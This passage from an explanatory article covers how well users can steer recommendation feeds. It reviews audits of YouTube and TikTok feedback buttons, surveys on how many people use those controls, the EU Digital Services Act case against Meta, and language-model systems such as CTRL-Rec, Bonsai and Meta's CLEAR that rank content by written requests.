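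The accounts also had different histories. A scripted account had watched little except its assigned topic, and it stopped watching that topic before it started pressing buttons. The volunteers had real accounts and kept using them. If someone rejected a war video in March and watched another in April, Mozilla would still count a third as a bad recommendation. Mozilla acknowledges that what people watched after rejecting a video may have justified some of these recommendations. The difference in histories matters even more for deletion, because 40 rounds of deleting could erase nearly everything a scripted account had watched, while a volunteer deleted one video from a history of perhaps thousands.

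The audits also defined similarity differently. Mozilla's assistants compared pairs of videos, and two videos from one channel are often alike, so a button that removes a channel does well on this measure. Liu and colleagues classified whole channels by topic. When their accounts blocked channels, those channels almost disappeared from the home page, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16 to 24% of it. This can only be part of the explanation, because "don't recommend channel" was still Mozilla's most effective button when the researchers looked only at pairs from different channels.

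Liu and colleagues also point out that Mozilla's volunteers could still press YouTube's own buttons. Some may therefore have sent more than one kind of message, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. This is unlikely to explain why "not interested" did so much worse than "don't recommend channel", since both groups had the same YouTube buttons.

Mozilla suggested that the better buttons worked because users might read them as instructions, while "dislike" and "not interested" express a feeling. MIT Technology Review (2022) repeated this explanation, contrasting giving YouTube an order with expressing a sentiment. The results from the scripted accounts are evidence against it, because the most effective button in those tests expressed a feeling.

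Both audits found that the controls had less effect on the recommendations beside a playing video than on those on the home page. In Liu and colleagues' audit, no method significantly reduced the topic beside a playing video. The video someone has just opened is strong evidence about what they will watch next, and it probably outweighs an earlier press of a button. Ana could therefore clear her home page of comedy, open one comedy clip that a friend sent her, and find a column of comedy beside it.

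### TikTok, and what happens after a lapse

Newer evidence comes from TikTok's "For You" feed, which relies heavily on how long people watch. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's mobile app in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. To solve a problem in earlier audits, they copied one scripted account's viewing history to several other accounts by replaying the messages that the app sends to TikTok. Each account could then do something different, starting from the same history.

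The first account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic. The topic made up 44.5% of the feed for both cooking and sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, the feed was 8.5% cooking, 1.5% sports betting and 1.5% fitness.

In a first test with cooking, copied accounts that kept watching cooking videos had 30.5% cooking in their next 200 videos, and copies that skipped them had 16%. Copies that marked them "not interested" had 4.75%, which was statistically indistinguishable from a feed with no history. These copies watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button worked even though their viewing time suggested they were interested.

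Across fifteen further runs, five per topic, "not interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five. The researchers then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. They called it a relapse if such an account was shown significantly more of the topic than its twin, which kept rejecting it. Accounts relapsed in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping and in 5 after "not interested". Relapse was rarest for sports betting.

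When someone presses a button to see less of a topic and later watches it again, the recommender may be right to bring it back. Somebody who was sick of cooking videos in March may be planning a dinner in May. But a person who is trying to give up gambling, and who watches one betting video on a bad night, would want the earlier request to stand. Viewing time looks the same in both cases. When someone presses the button, the platform could ask whether the request is for now or until further notice, so that it wouldn't have to guess from later viewing.

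Kaplan and colleagues caution that real users may well see less change than their test accounts did, because the accounts followed a single topic, kept pressing the button and did not switch to a new topic. Even a statistically significant change may fall short of what users expected.

The 84% reduction on TikTok is close to the 88% on YouTube's home page, so persistent use of "not interested" has now worked for scripted accounts on two platforms. This doesn't show that the buttons have improved since 2022, because the newer audit tested a different company. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings hold only for a short time. TikTok banned five of the study's scripted accounts towards the end of the audit and fifteen more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't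 run the audit at all.

### How many people know about the controls and use them

Even a working button doesn't help people who don't know about it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and weighted the answers to match the ages and genders of American YouTube users. They asked people whether they had used the button only if they knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations. Those who had used it rated how well it worked from 1 to 5.

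| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

People trusted the best-known button least. They rated "don't recommend channel" above "not interested", which fits what Mozilla's volunteers experienced better than it fits the results from the scripted accounts. Users can also check whether blocking a channel worked by seeing if the channel comes back.

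If 56% know about "not interested" and 83% of those have used it, somewhat under half of users with unwanted recommendations have pressed it at some point. But at the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, staff from most of the seven platforms said that at most a few percent of users actively use controls other than following accounts. The gap is smaller than it looks, because somebody who pressed a button once two years ago would say yes in a survey but wouldn't count as an active user. The survey participants also take paid surveys online, so they may know websites better than most people.

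The design of these controls strongly affects how often people use them. Superbloom's *Dark patterns in user controls*, a usability study done with Mozilla, argued that many of YouTube's apparent controls were dark patterns, meaning designs that steer people against their own interests. On TikTok, users find "not interested" by holding a finger on the video or opening the "Share" menu, which is an odd place for a way to reject something. On YouTube, sending negative feedback about a recommendation took at least two clicks, and Mozilla's extension reduced this to one. Volunteers with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. That difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people pressed buttons constantly. Among volunteers with no more than 50 presses, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was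 significant. One platform told the workshop that making a control easier to find had increased participation up to tenfold.

Easier buttons won't reach everyone. Mozilla's volunteers had installed an extension whose main feature was a button for rejecting videos, yet only 27% of them ever used it. (About a sixth of them had no button to press, so the rate among those who did was nearer a third.)

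Defaults affect far more people than settings users have to turn on themselves. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on, 0.72% did, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. The gap suggests that about a third of users kept whichever setting Meta gave them, so neither number measures the share of people who want like counts hidden. For the same reason, low use of a control isn't evidence that users are happy with the feed.

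### Buttons that please without working

*Putting Users in Control of their Recommendations* (Harper and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which users of a film recommender could adjust how much popularity and recency counted in their lists. Users rated the lists they had adjusted much more highly, and they chose quite different settings, so no single setting would have suited them all. This is good evidence for giving people sliders, though people may also like a list better because they helped make it.

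Vaccaro and colleagues tested that possibility in *The Illusion of Control* (2018) with a social media feed that had some control settings that worked and some that behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls did anything. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves. A company could therefore add a slider, see satisfaction rise in an A/B test (an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product) and conclude that it had given people control, even if the slider did nothing. To rule this out, the test needs a third version with a slider that has no effect. The silent button in Mozilla's control group serves this purpose.

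People can also underestimate a control's effect, because they notice the unwanted videos that remain and can't see the ones it removed. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* describes a survey of volunteers who had installed the extension. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% thought their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% thought they had, and 23.0% gave mixed answers. These volunteers had an interest in complaining about YouTube, as Mozilla more or less admits, so the results are weak evidence about other users. One of them reported that videos on music theory had gone from half of the home page to about a sixth, but still sounded unimpressed because the topic hadn't gone away.

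So neither satisfaction nor frustration is a good measure of steerability, the degree to which an instruction moves later recommendations in the intended direction. Measuring steerability requires comparing what users are shown with what they would have been shown without the instruction. A platform could easily make that comparison and tell the user the result, for example that a filter removed twelve videos that week.

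### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets legal requirements for these controls. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain in plain language in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and any options users have to change them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering information, it must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the information is ordered. Under Article 38, the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests.

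Meta offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but users had difficulty finding it and couldn't save it permanently, so they had to keep repeating a clear choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, asked Meta to respect that choice. Meta refused, so the group went to the District Court of Amsterdam, which ruled in its favour on 2 October 2025. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found a breach of Article 27 of the Digital Services Act. Jahangir (2025) reports in *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* that the court also found Meta's design to be a prohibited dark pattern under Article 25.

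The court gave Meta two weeks to change its apps. Meta said this was impossible and got a postponement from the appeal court, as EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025) describes. Meta introduced the changes for Dutch users in January 2026, according to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). Most users of the two apps in the Netherlands can now choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow.

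Meta still appealed. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* reports that one working day before the hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the substance of the ruling and argued about procedure, including whether the case had been urgent. The appeal court upheld the order on 10 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). The case was a request for a preliminary injunction (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026), and the order covers users in the Netherlands. But the case shows that a private group can enforce these articles in court without waiting for the European Commission.

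A platform has to disclose its options and make them easy to reach, but neither article sets a standard for how strongly "not interested" must affect the feed. A button as weak as the one Mozilla tested on YouTube could satisfy both. The option without profiling doesn't have to be any good either. In experiments that Facebook and Instagram ran in 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, people assigned to a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Their exposure to content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The figures suggest that leaving out profiling can cause other problems, but they don't show how the option suits somebody who picks it, because the participants hadn't asked for a chronological feed and the normal feed used quality filters as well as engagement predictions.

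For Ana, the chronological feed would be only as good as the list of accounts she follows. If she follows six Spanish teachers and no comedians, she will see Spanish posts in the order the teachers published them, whether or not she is ready for them.

### Goals that a menu of topics can't express

Suppose every control worked perfectly and Ana knew them all. She could choose "Spanish" from a menu, mute the comedians and set a thirty-minute limit, but the platform would still have no information about her deadline or her difficulty with speaking. A topic menu also puts a lecture about Spanish verbs and a recorded conversation in the same category, although she may need only one of them this week.

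A menu sets how much of a topic a person gets, but not the order in which it appears. A language learner needs the present tense before the subjunctive, and somebody training for a first marathon needs short runs before long ones. A menu also can't detect when a person has reached their goal. In July, after her conversation, Ana's feed would still be full of beginners' Spanish until she remembered to change the setting.

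Some goals are about how a person relates to a topic, and seeing more or less of the topic may not help with them. A man who is giving up betting wants no tips or odds, but hearing from people who quit might help him. A filter for betting would remove their stories along with the tips and odds. Someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants to cook again has the same problem, as does a voter who wants to understand her opponents without being enraged by them. These people could describe what they want in a sentence or two, but they wouldn't find it on a list of topics.

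A general video platform would need a separate form for languages, marathons, gambling and everything else people try to do. Designers could keep adding these forms, but many users might not notice them. Liu and colleagues found that 44% of users hadn't noticed one existing button.

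## How can a written request change a ranking?

A ranking score is a sum of numbers, so "I want to hold a conversation in Spanish by June" can't affect it until something turns the sentence into a number for each video. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can do this by reading Ana's request next to a description of a video and rating how well they fit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the rating to the usual score as one more term:

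$$\text{score}(u,i,r)=\text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i)+w_{\text{control}}\,v(u,i,r)$$

The base score is the weighted sum of signals from before, $r$ is the request, and $v(u,i,r)$ estimates how satisfied user $u$ would be with item $i$, given that request. The weight $w_{\text{control}}$ sets how much the request counts against everything else. Here is how it would work for three videos, with invented numbers:

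| Video | Base score | Fit to request | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Slow Spanish news | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Grammar lesson | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

The news passes the comedy clip when $0.50+0.90w>0.80+0.10w$, or when the weight is above 0.375. The grammar lesson passes the clip only when the weight is above 0.75. Between those values Ana gets the news, then the comedy, then the lesson, which may suit her at eleven at night. No weight can lift the lesson above the news, because the news has both the higher base score and the better fit. If Ana needs the lesson first, the ratings themselves would have to change.

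Dropping the base score would be a mistake, since people put only a small part of what they like into a request. Ana won't think to write that she prefers short videos or can't stand one particular teacher, but her history may show it. (Whether she or the platform should choose the weight is the earlier question about paternalism again.)

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. A platform with a billion videos can't query a language model about each one every time someone types a request, and the workarounds limit what a request can do.

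### Re-ranking a short list

The simplest design leaves retrieval unchanged, so the ordinary recommender picks a few hundred candidates and a language model rates only those. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built for X, though its users moved sliders instead of writing requests.

Each slider stood for one of 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, achievement and tradition. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system scored a post by multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results. A post rated 6 for caring and 0 for everything else would score 6 for someone who set caring to 1, and −6 for someone who set it to −1. On 4,562 posts that people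 had labelled, GPT-4o was about as accurate as a person. Its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single annotator's differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

Fixed values also save money. GPT-4o's rating of a post for "tradition" is the same for every user, so the platform pays for it only once. With free-form requests, a model has to rate each post again for each new request.

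In the first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed side by side. One kept X's order, and the other ranked the same pool of up to about 270 posts by a value that mattered to the participant. People correctly identified the feed with more of that value in 76.1% of trials (guessing would give 50%). In the second experiment, 250 people set sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. So people can recognise the effect of one value fairly well, but have trouble recognising the effect of a combination.

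Among participants who could use all 19 sliders, the new order had almost nothing in common with X's. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.06. This shows only that the sliders changed the order a great deal, since a shuffled feed would also have a tau near zero. It isn't enough to establish Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The recognition task doesn't establish it either, because participants had to say which feed matched the sliders, not which one they would rather read.

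A short list of candidate posts also limits what a request can change. If a user wanted more posts expressing achievement and none of the candidates did, the system had nothing to promote. The first experiment avoided this problem by testing only values that appeared in at least one candidate post.

This problem could be severe for Ana. If one video in 500 on her platform suited her request, a random batch of 270 would contain no suitable videos 58% of the time, because $0.998^{270}\approx 0.58$. Her real odds are probably worse, since retrieval selects videos based on her history. If the batch had no suitable video, the re-ranker would still have to put something first, whatever the weight, perhaps a video of a comedian joking about his Spanish lessons.

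### Letting the request choose the sources

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, get around this by using the request before they collect any posts. Bonsai builds custom feeds for Bluesky in four steps:

1. The user describes a feed in ordinary language. GPT-4o turns the description into a list of sources (accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds) and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both.
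2. The system collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days.
3. GPT-4o rates every post from 0 to 10 against the user's wishes. Posts rated 0 disappear.
4. The system ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings with weights that the user picks from a few presets.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, used it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Annotators then compared posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant, and another 7% to be posts that should have been excluded. Several participants were pleased to find posts they would otherwise have missed. Others liked being able to press "like" out of politeness without an algorithm learning from it, which better interpretation of clicks could not offer them.

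Bonsai uses a lot of computing. A feed with ten sources could need a thousand ratings before its owner sees a post, and the system checks for new posts every half hour. El Malki and colleagues think large platforms are unlikely to adopt the design in its current form. They suggest language models could help people set their goals, while models that need less computing do most of the ranking.

### Distilling the judgements into embeddings

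CTRL-Rec is a design along those lines. It uses two embedding models, much like Instagram's retrieval stage, but the user's embedding, $f(u,r)$, also takes in the request. With $g(i)$ as the item's embedding, training adjusts both models until

$$v(u,i,r)\approx f(u,r)\cdot g(i).$$

The dot means the computer multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Real embeddings are much longer, but if Ana's request had the embedding (1, 0.5) and a Spanish recording had (0.7, 0.4), the fit would be 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9.

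The platform can compute $g(i)$ for every item in advance. When Ana types a request, the platform computes one new embedding, and the rest is multiplication, which computers do very quickly. Her request can therefore bring up items that her history never would have. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, this method would need at least a hundred million times less computing than asking a language model about each item.

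Engineers call this distillation, because a cheap model learns to reproduce the judgements of an expensive one. The judgements came from MovieLens, a research collection of about 32 million ratings of some 87,000 films:

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash invented requests for users sampled from MovieLens. They covered ten categories, including passing moods, lasting rules, hopes of developing a new taste, and logical conditions such as 1990s horror without zombies.
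3. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rated how well randomly chosen films matched the requests, from 1 to 5. The researchers used the average of the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A model that put 40% on a 3 and 60% on a 4 would produce 3.6.
4. The two embedding models learned to reproduce these ratings from 220,000 examples.

The embeddings learned from one language model's predictions of what imaginary users would like, so they also learned its mistakes. No person judged whether a film suited a request.

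Adding the fit directly to the base score, as the formula does, worked worse than ranking all the films separately by each measure and combining the ranks. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because the two scores had very differently shaped distributions. For example, if the model kept Ana's three videos in the same order of fit but gave the comedy 0.50, the lesson 0.52 and the news 0.54, the news would need a weight above 7.5, instead of 0.375, to pass the comedy. Combining ranks avoids this problem because it ignores how close together the scores are. The comedy is first by base score and third by fit, while the news is second by base score and first by fit. If the lowest total wins, the news passes the comedy when $2+w<1+3w$, or $w>0.5$. But ranks also hide real differences, since a perfect match and a mediocre one may be only one place apart.

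The results can be good even for odd requests. When asked for films with the feel of *Her* but not about AI, the system returned *Garden State*, *Once*, *Lars and the Real Girl*, *The Station Agent* and *Beginners*. For "movies with a green ogre" it listed *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, although there are other Shrek films. A ranking always returns something, and a user who doesn't know the subject well may not notice where the good matches end.

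### How much control did CTRL-Rec give people?

Carroll and colleagues first tested how far requests could move a list of recommendations. They picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to turn one user's top ten films into the other's. One method searched for the best combination of genre and decade filters. The other added requests from a language model, which compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, checked the result and tried again, up to three times. The researchers measured the distance between two lists by comparing their average embeddings. Filters alone removed much of the distance. Requests cut what remained by about 30% for lists that started out similar, and by up to about 45% for lists that started far apart.

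A persistent writer can achieve this when she can see the target list, but Ana doesn't have a list of the ten videos that would make her fluent.

The second test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the filters plus a text box, in varying order. They rated each version on a seven-point scale.

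| | Text box and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Could express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Took a lot of effort | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Films marked "interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Films already watched | 5% | 15% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "interested" were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the text box made people more satisfied without reducing engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a modest drop.

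Participants could also see which version had the text box, so some of the gain may be the illusion of control that Vaccaro found. The study had no dummy text box to rule this out. The drop in films already watched is harder to explain this way, because it depends on what the system showed.

The participants were on average 27 years old and keen on films, and the researchers recruited some of them from among their own acquaintances. Most of the films were probably in the language models' training data, but a newly uploaded video won't be. The session ended before anyone could watch a recommended film, so satisfaction here means that a list looked promising.

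The study also provides little evidence about how to balance requests against history, because the request had a weight of 0.995. The paper describes the method as interpolating between the two rankings. If the base ranking, which reflects past taste, got the remaining 0.005, one place in the ranking by fit to the request counted as much as 199 places in the base ranking. With tens of thousands of films to rank, past taste could still affect the order, but the request clearly had more influence.

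### A profile that the user can edit

Ana's goal will last until June, so she shouldn't have to type it every evening. A natural-language profile would store it as a short, readable description that the recommender uses and she can change. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the user's embedding with such a text. The system writes a summary from her ratings or behaviour, she corrects it, and the recommender uses only the corrected text. Without this restriction, Ana could delete a sentence and still get the same videos because of numbers in an embedding she can't see.

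In one invented example, a user liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek* but disliked *The Hangover*. The system's summary of his tastes includes a dislike of romantic comedies, and it recommends *The Waterboy*. When he writes that he dislikes films about drunken behaviour and young people's antics but enjoys more refined romantic comedies, the system recommends *Roman Holiday*. A rating of *The Hangover* could not have shown which of its qualities he disliked.

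A readable profile would also let people say what they would like to become interested in, which their past behaviour can't show. Somebody whose tastes had changed could rewrite a line instead of waiting months for the system to adjust, and a new user with no history could start by writing a paragraph. There is some evidence that written descriptions can work for new users. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, asked people to describe their preferences and to rate items. For people with few ratings, language models that used only the descriptions were competitive with standard methods that used the ratings.

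Radlinski and colleagues describe several difficulties with written profiles. A longer profile captures more but takes more work to check. Most people describe their tastes loosely ("I like sci-fi"), so they may find it easier to choose between ready-made phrases than to write their own. People also act in ways that contradict their descriptions. One suggestion is to divide the profile into a part the user has confirmed and a part the system has inferred. That would suit Ana well. "Wants to speak Spanish by June" belongs in the first part, and "watches comedy after ten" in the second, where she can leave it or delete it.

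*TEARS* (Penaloza, Gouvert and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the strict condition by aligning the embedding of an editable summary with the embedding that an ordinary recommender learns from behaviour. This produced better recommendations than the standard models used for comparison. In simulations, both large and small edits to the summary changed the results in the intended direction, but this was not tested with users.

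### Does editing the profile work?

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the usual film genres, 19 in all, and with 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where people record whether a film contains things that others may want to avoid. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote a profile for each of ten MovieLens users. The researchers then added a sentence to the profile, asking for more or less of one of these 94 tags, such as films in which the dog dies. Across the ten users, this made 940 requests for more and 940 for less.

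In each case the system ranked 100 films, 50 with the tag and 50 without. That gives 2,500 pairs of one tagged and one untagged film. The measure is the share of pairs in which the tagged film ranks higher, which should rise after a request for more and fall after a request for less.

| How the system ranked films | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model rated each film | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
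| Similarity of embeddings | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |
| Language model, told which films had the tag | +13.0 points | −16.8 points |

The language model moved films in the right direction for 89 of the 94 tags when the user wanted more of a tag, and for 76 when the user wanted less. But the movements were small. For example, a request to avoid films in which a dog dies changed the order of only a net three or so pairs in 2,500.

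Missing information explains much of this. The model had only a film's title and a short description, which seldom includes what happens to the dog. When Zhou and colleagues told it which films had the tag, requests for less worked about six times as well. A larger model would have learned more plots, but on a video site it would still need a good description of each new upload. For Ana's request, a person or a program would have to record how fast people speak in each video and whether they leave time for an answer.

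Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence (−3.8 points versus −2.7 for requests for "less"), probably because a rewrite removes lines that contradict the new wish. So if Ana wants less stand-up comedy, deleting "loves stand-up comedy" from her profile would probably work better than only adding a complaint at the end.

### Requests that go wrong

The second row of the table shows a worse failure, in which the embedding method gave people more of what they had asked to see less of. An ordinary embedding model places texts about the same subject close together, so "does not want war films" ends up near descriptions of war films. CTRL-Rec also uses embeddings, but its training included requests with exclusions, so $f(u,r)$ can learn to point away from what the user rejects. The *Her* example suggests that it sometimes does, but neither of CTRL-Rec's two tests examined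 exclusions separately.

When a user asks for "less" of something, even correctly ranking it lower may not be enough. Someone who can't bear to watch a dog die needs the film removed rather than moved down six places. Bonsai's rule of removing posts rated 0 suits this case better. But errors are worse with a filter, because users can't point out that a good post was wrongly removed if they never see it.

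Some people want their requests to be vague. One Letterboxd participant started with a detailed request, then deliberately made it less specific so that the system could surprise her. Vagueness is a problem when a user has something definite in mind but can't put it into words. A Bonsai participant wanted fewer posts in which people mention a tool they have made, but they weren't quite advertisements and he didn't know how to describe them. Another tried to describe her sense of humour. Pointing to two or three examples would convey wishes like these better than writing a paragraph, and several participants asked for a way to do that.

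Some requests are clear but need data that the system doesn't have. One participant asked Bonsai for people in the area and for accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no access to either kind of data but produced a feed anyway, which the participant found overwhelming. A text box accepts any sentence, so unlike a menu, it doesn't show users what the system can do.

Requests about the whole feed fail when a model rates one video at a time. Suppose Ana asks for ten videos, half comedy and half Spanish. Every comedy clip and every Spanish video fits her request, so the model gives them all the same high mark. The base score then breaks the tie, and if it favors comedy, Ana gets ten comedy clips. To meet her request, the system would have to choose the ten videos together, for instance by filling five places from each group. Carroll and colleagues leave such requests to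 future work. Zhou and colleagues also leave out the request "do not encourage me to watch more than two movies per week", which no order of films can satisfy, since the system would have to stop recommending.

Writing and refining requests takes effort. Of the fifteen participants in the Bonsai study, four kept refining their feeds and found it worthwhile, five made minimal changes and were content, and six were disappointed by their first feed and then abandoned it or built another. One participant was very happy with his filters for political posts but didn't want to keep editing them. He said he wanted more control, but "I also want to continue to be lazy". That is reasonable, so a written request will probably have to work alongside signals from behaviour.

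### When the request names a goal and no topic

A language model's ranking for "Help me sleep earlier" is a guess, even though the request is short and clear and excludes nothing, because it gives the result Ana wants without specifying which videos would produce it. The model might promote advice about sleep or recordings of rain, or remove serials that end on a cliffhanger. The most effective feed could be one dull enough that Ana puts her phone down at half past ten.

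Suppose a lively video of sleep tips has a fit of 0.95 and keeps people up ten minutes longer on average. A documentary about canal locks has a fit of 0.20, and people who watch it go to bed fifteen minutes earlier on average. If their base scores are equal, the sleep tips rank higher at any positive weight. A larger weight makes the ranking follow the request more closely, but Ana gets less sleep.

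The fit $v(u,i,r)$ estimates whether Ana would approve of a video, given what she wrote, rather than how much the video would contribute to her goal in the causal sense defined earlier. The distinction hardly matters for a request like "films from the 1990s", because showing the right films satisfies it. It matters more when the user has a goal, because videos can look right to her without helping her reach it.

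The guess can still be useful. Language models are trained on a good deal of text about sleep and language teaching, and their guesses may be as sound as advice from a well-read friend. If Ana adds that she freezes when anyone answers, a good model might give higher ratings to videos that ask a question and pause for her reply, and rate the slow news lower, since a newsreader never waits for an answer. Using the model's guess is a sensible first choice when nobody has any results to go on.

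But this advice remains untested. The evidence for these systems is that people recognised their values in a feed, annotators found posts relevant, and film lovers found a list appealing. A system could do well on all of these measures without improving Ana's Spanish. If she watched the slow news every night and still froze in March, the programme's rating for fit to her request would stay at 0.90, because a model bases the ratings on descriptions, not on what happened to people who watched.

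## What happened when large platforms let users write to their feeds?

Bonsai and CTRL-Rec, the two text-box systems in the last section, had 34 human testers between them. Since December 2025, Meta has offered written controls to the users of Instagram, Threads and Facebook, and in the autumn of 2026 its engineers published two papers on systems of this kind. Both papers include experiments that randomly assigned live users to different versions. The experiments provide good evidence that stating an interest changes a feed, but they don't measure whether anyone got closer to a goal.

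### What users can now write

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in the United States on 10 December 2025, at first only for Reels, its short-video feed. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a page with an AI-written summary of the user's interests, where she can type topics she wants to see more or less of. She can also delete mistaken interests from the summary, Instagram's Tessa Lyons told Leib and Dunn (2025) in *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature*. The control reached Explore in April 2026 and the main feed on 10 June. Instagram now labels posts it recommends because of a listed interest, with text such as "From Running".

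Threads, Meta's rival to X, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026. A user publishes a post that begins with those words and asks for more or less of something, and her feed adjusts for three days, according to Meta (2026). Other users can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

Facebook's version arrived in October 2026 (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Users can now list topics for their main feed and Reels. After pressing "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, they may get a follow-up question, which they can answer in their own words. Meta promises in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations will respond within the same session.

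YouTube has also launched something similar to Dear Algo, and X uses its chatbot Grok to help people refine their interests, according to Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*. TikTok and Pinterest offer menus of the older kind. TikTok has topic sliders, and Pinterest lets people reduce AI-generated pictures by category, as Engadget's *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* explains.

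In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter tested Instagram's control by adding "snowboarding" and returning to Reels. The first clip was labeled "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. One clip on one account proves little, but it helps distinguish two possible problems: the feed may ignore a request, or it may respond with the wrong videos. Meta's own figures cover both problems.

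### From a phrase to a video

Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system behind Instagram's control. It combines the readable profile that Radlinski and colleagues proposed with changes to both retrieval and ranking:

1. A small language model reads a selection of the user's recent activity, chosen to cover many topics, and proposes interests in words.
2. The system searches the user's own history for activity that matches each proposal. It drops proposals with fewer than three matches, and treats two phrases as duplicates if they rest on the same activity.
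3. Instagram displays some of the remaining interests. The user can remove them or add her own. The system stores her edits separately from the model's guesses, and her edits override the guesses until she changes them.
4. Each interest brings in candidates by several routes. One searches for the words, another for nearby embeddings, and a third starts from the matching activity and looks for videos that appeal to the same people. A generative model can suggest more.
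5. Videos for a newly added interest get a temporary bonus in the ranking score, and the system can reserve a few of the top places for them.
6. A counter tracks how much the user has recently seen of each interest. When the count is high, the system holds back further videos on it, and when the count falls, it fetches more.

Ana has watched no Spanish videos, so the language model could not have proposed Spanish, and step 2 would have rejected it anyway. If she types it in herself, the system skips that test. The word and embedding searches find her first Spanish videos, and the ordinary recommender learns from her reactions which kinds she watches. She gets Spanish videos because she asked for them, but her behaviour soon affects which ones. If she skips the drills and watches the travel videos, her feed may fill with videos of Seville again.

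Step 6 uses a counter because a bonus for every matching video would let one interest flood the feed. In a six-day randomized test, a faster counter with adjusted limits reduced Meta's measure of flooding by 15.4%. Limiting flooding makes sense for most interests, but Ana may want a feed full of Spanish in the last week of May, and the system cannot detect that this week is different.

### How accurate is the list?

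Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to check the interests that the system displayed for them. They gave 7,261 ratings, and about 88.5% of the interests were accurate. The reasons for rejecting the others are more interesting:

| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Had viewed such content without being interested in it | 41% |
| The interest had passed | 29% |
| No interest in it | 21% |
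| Other | about 9% |

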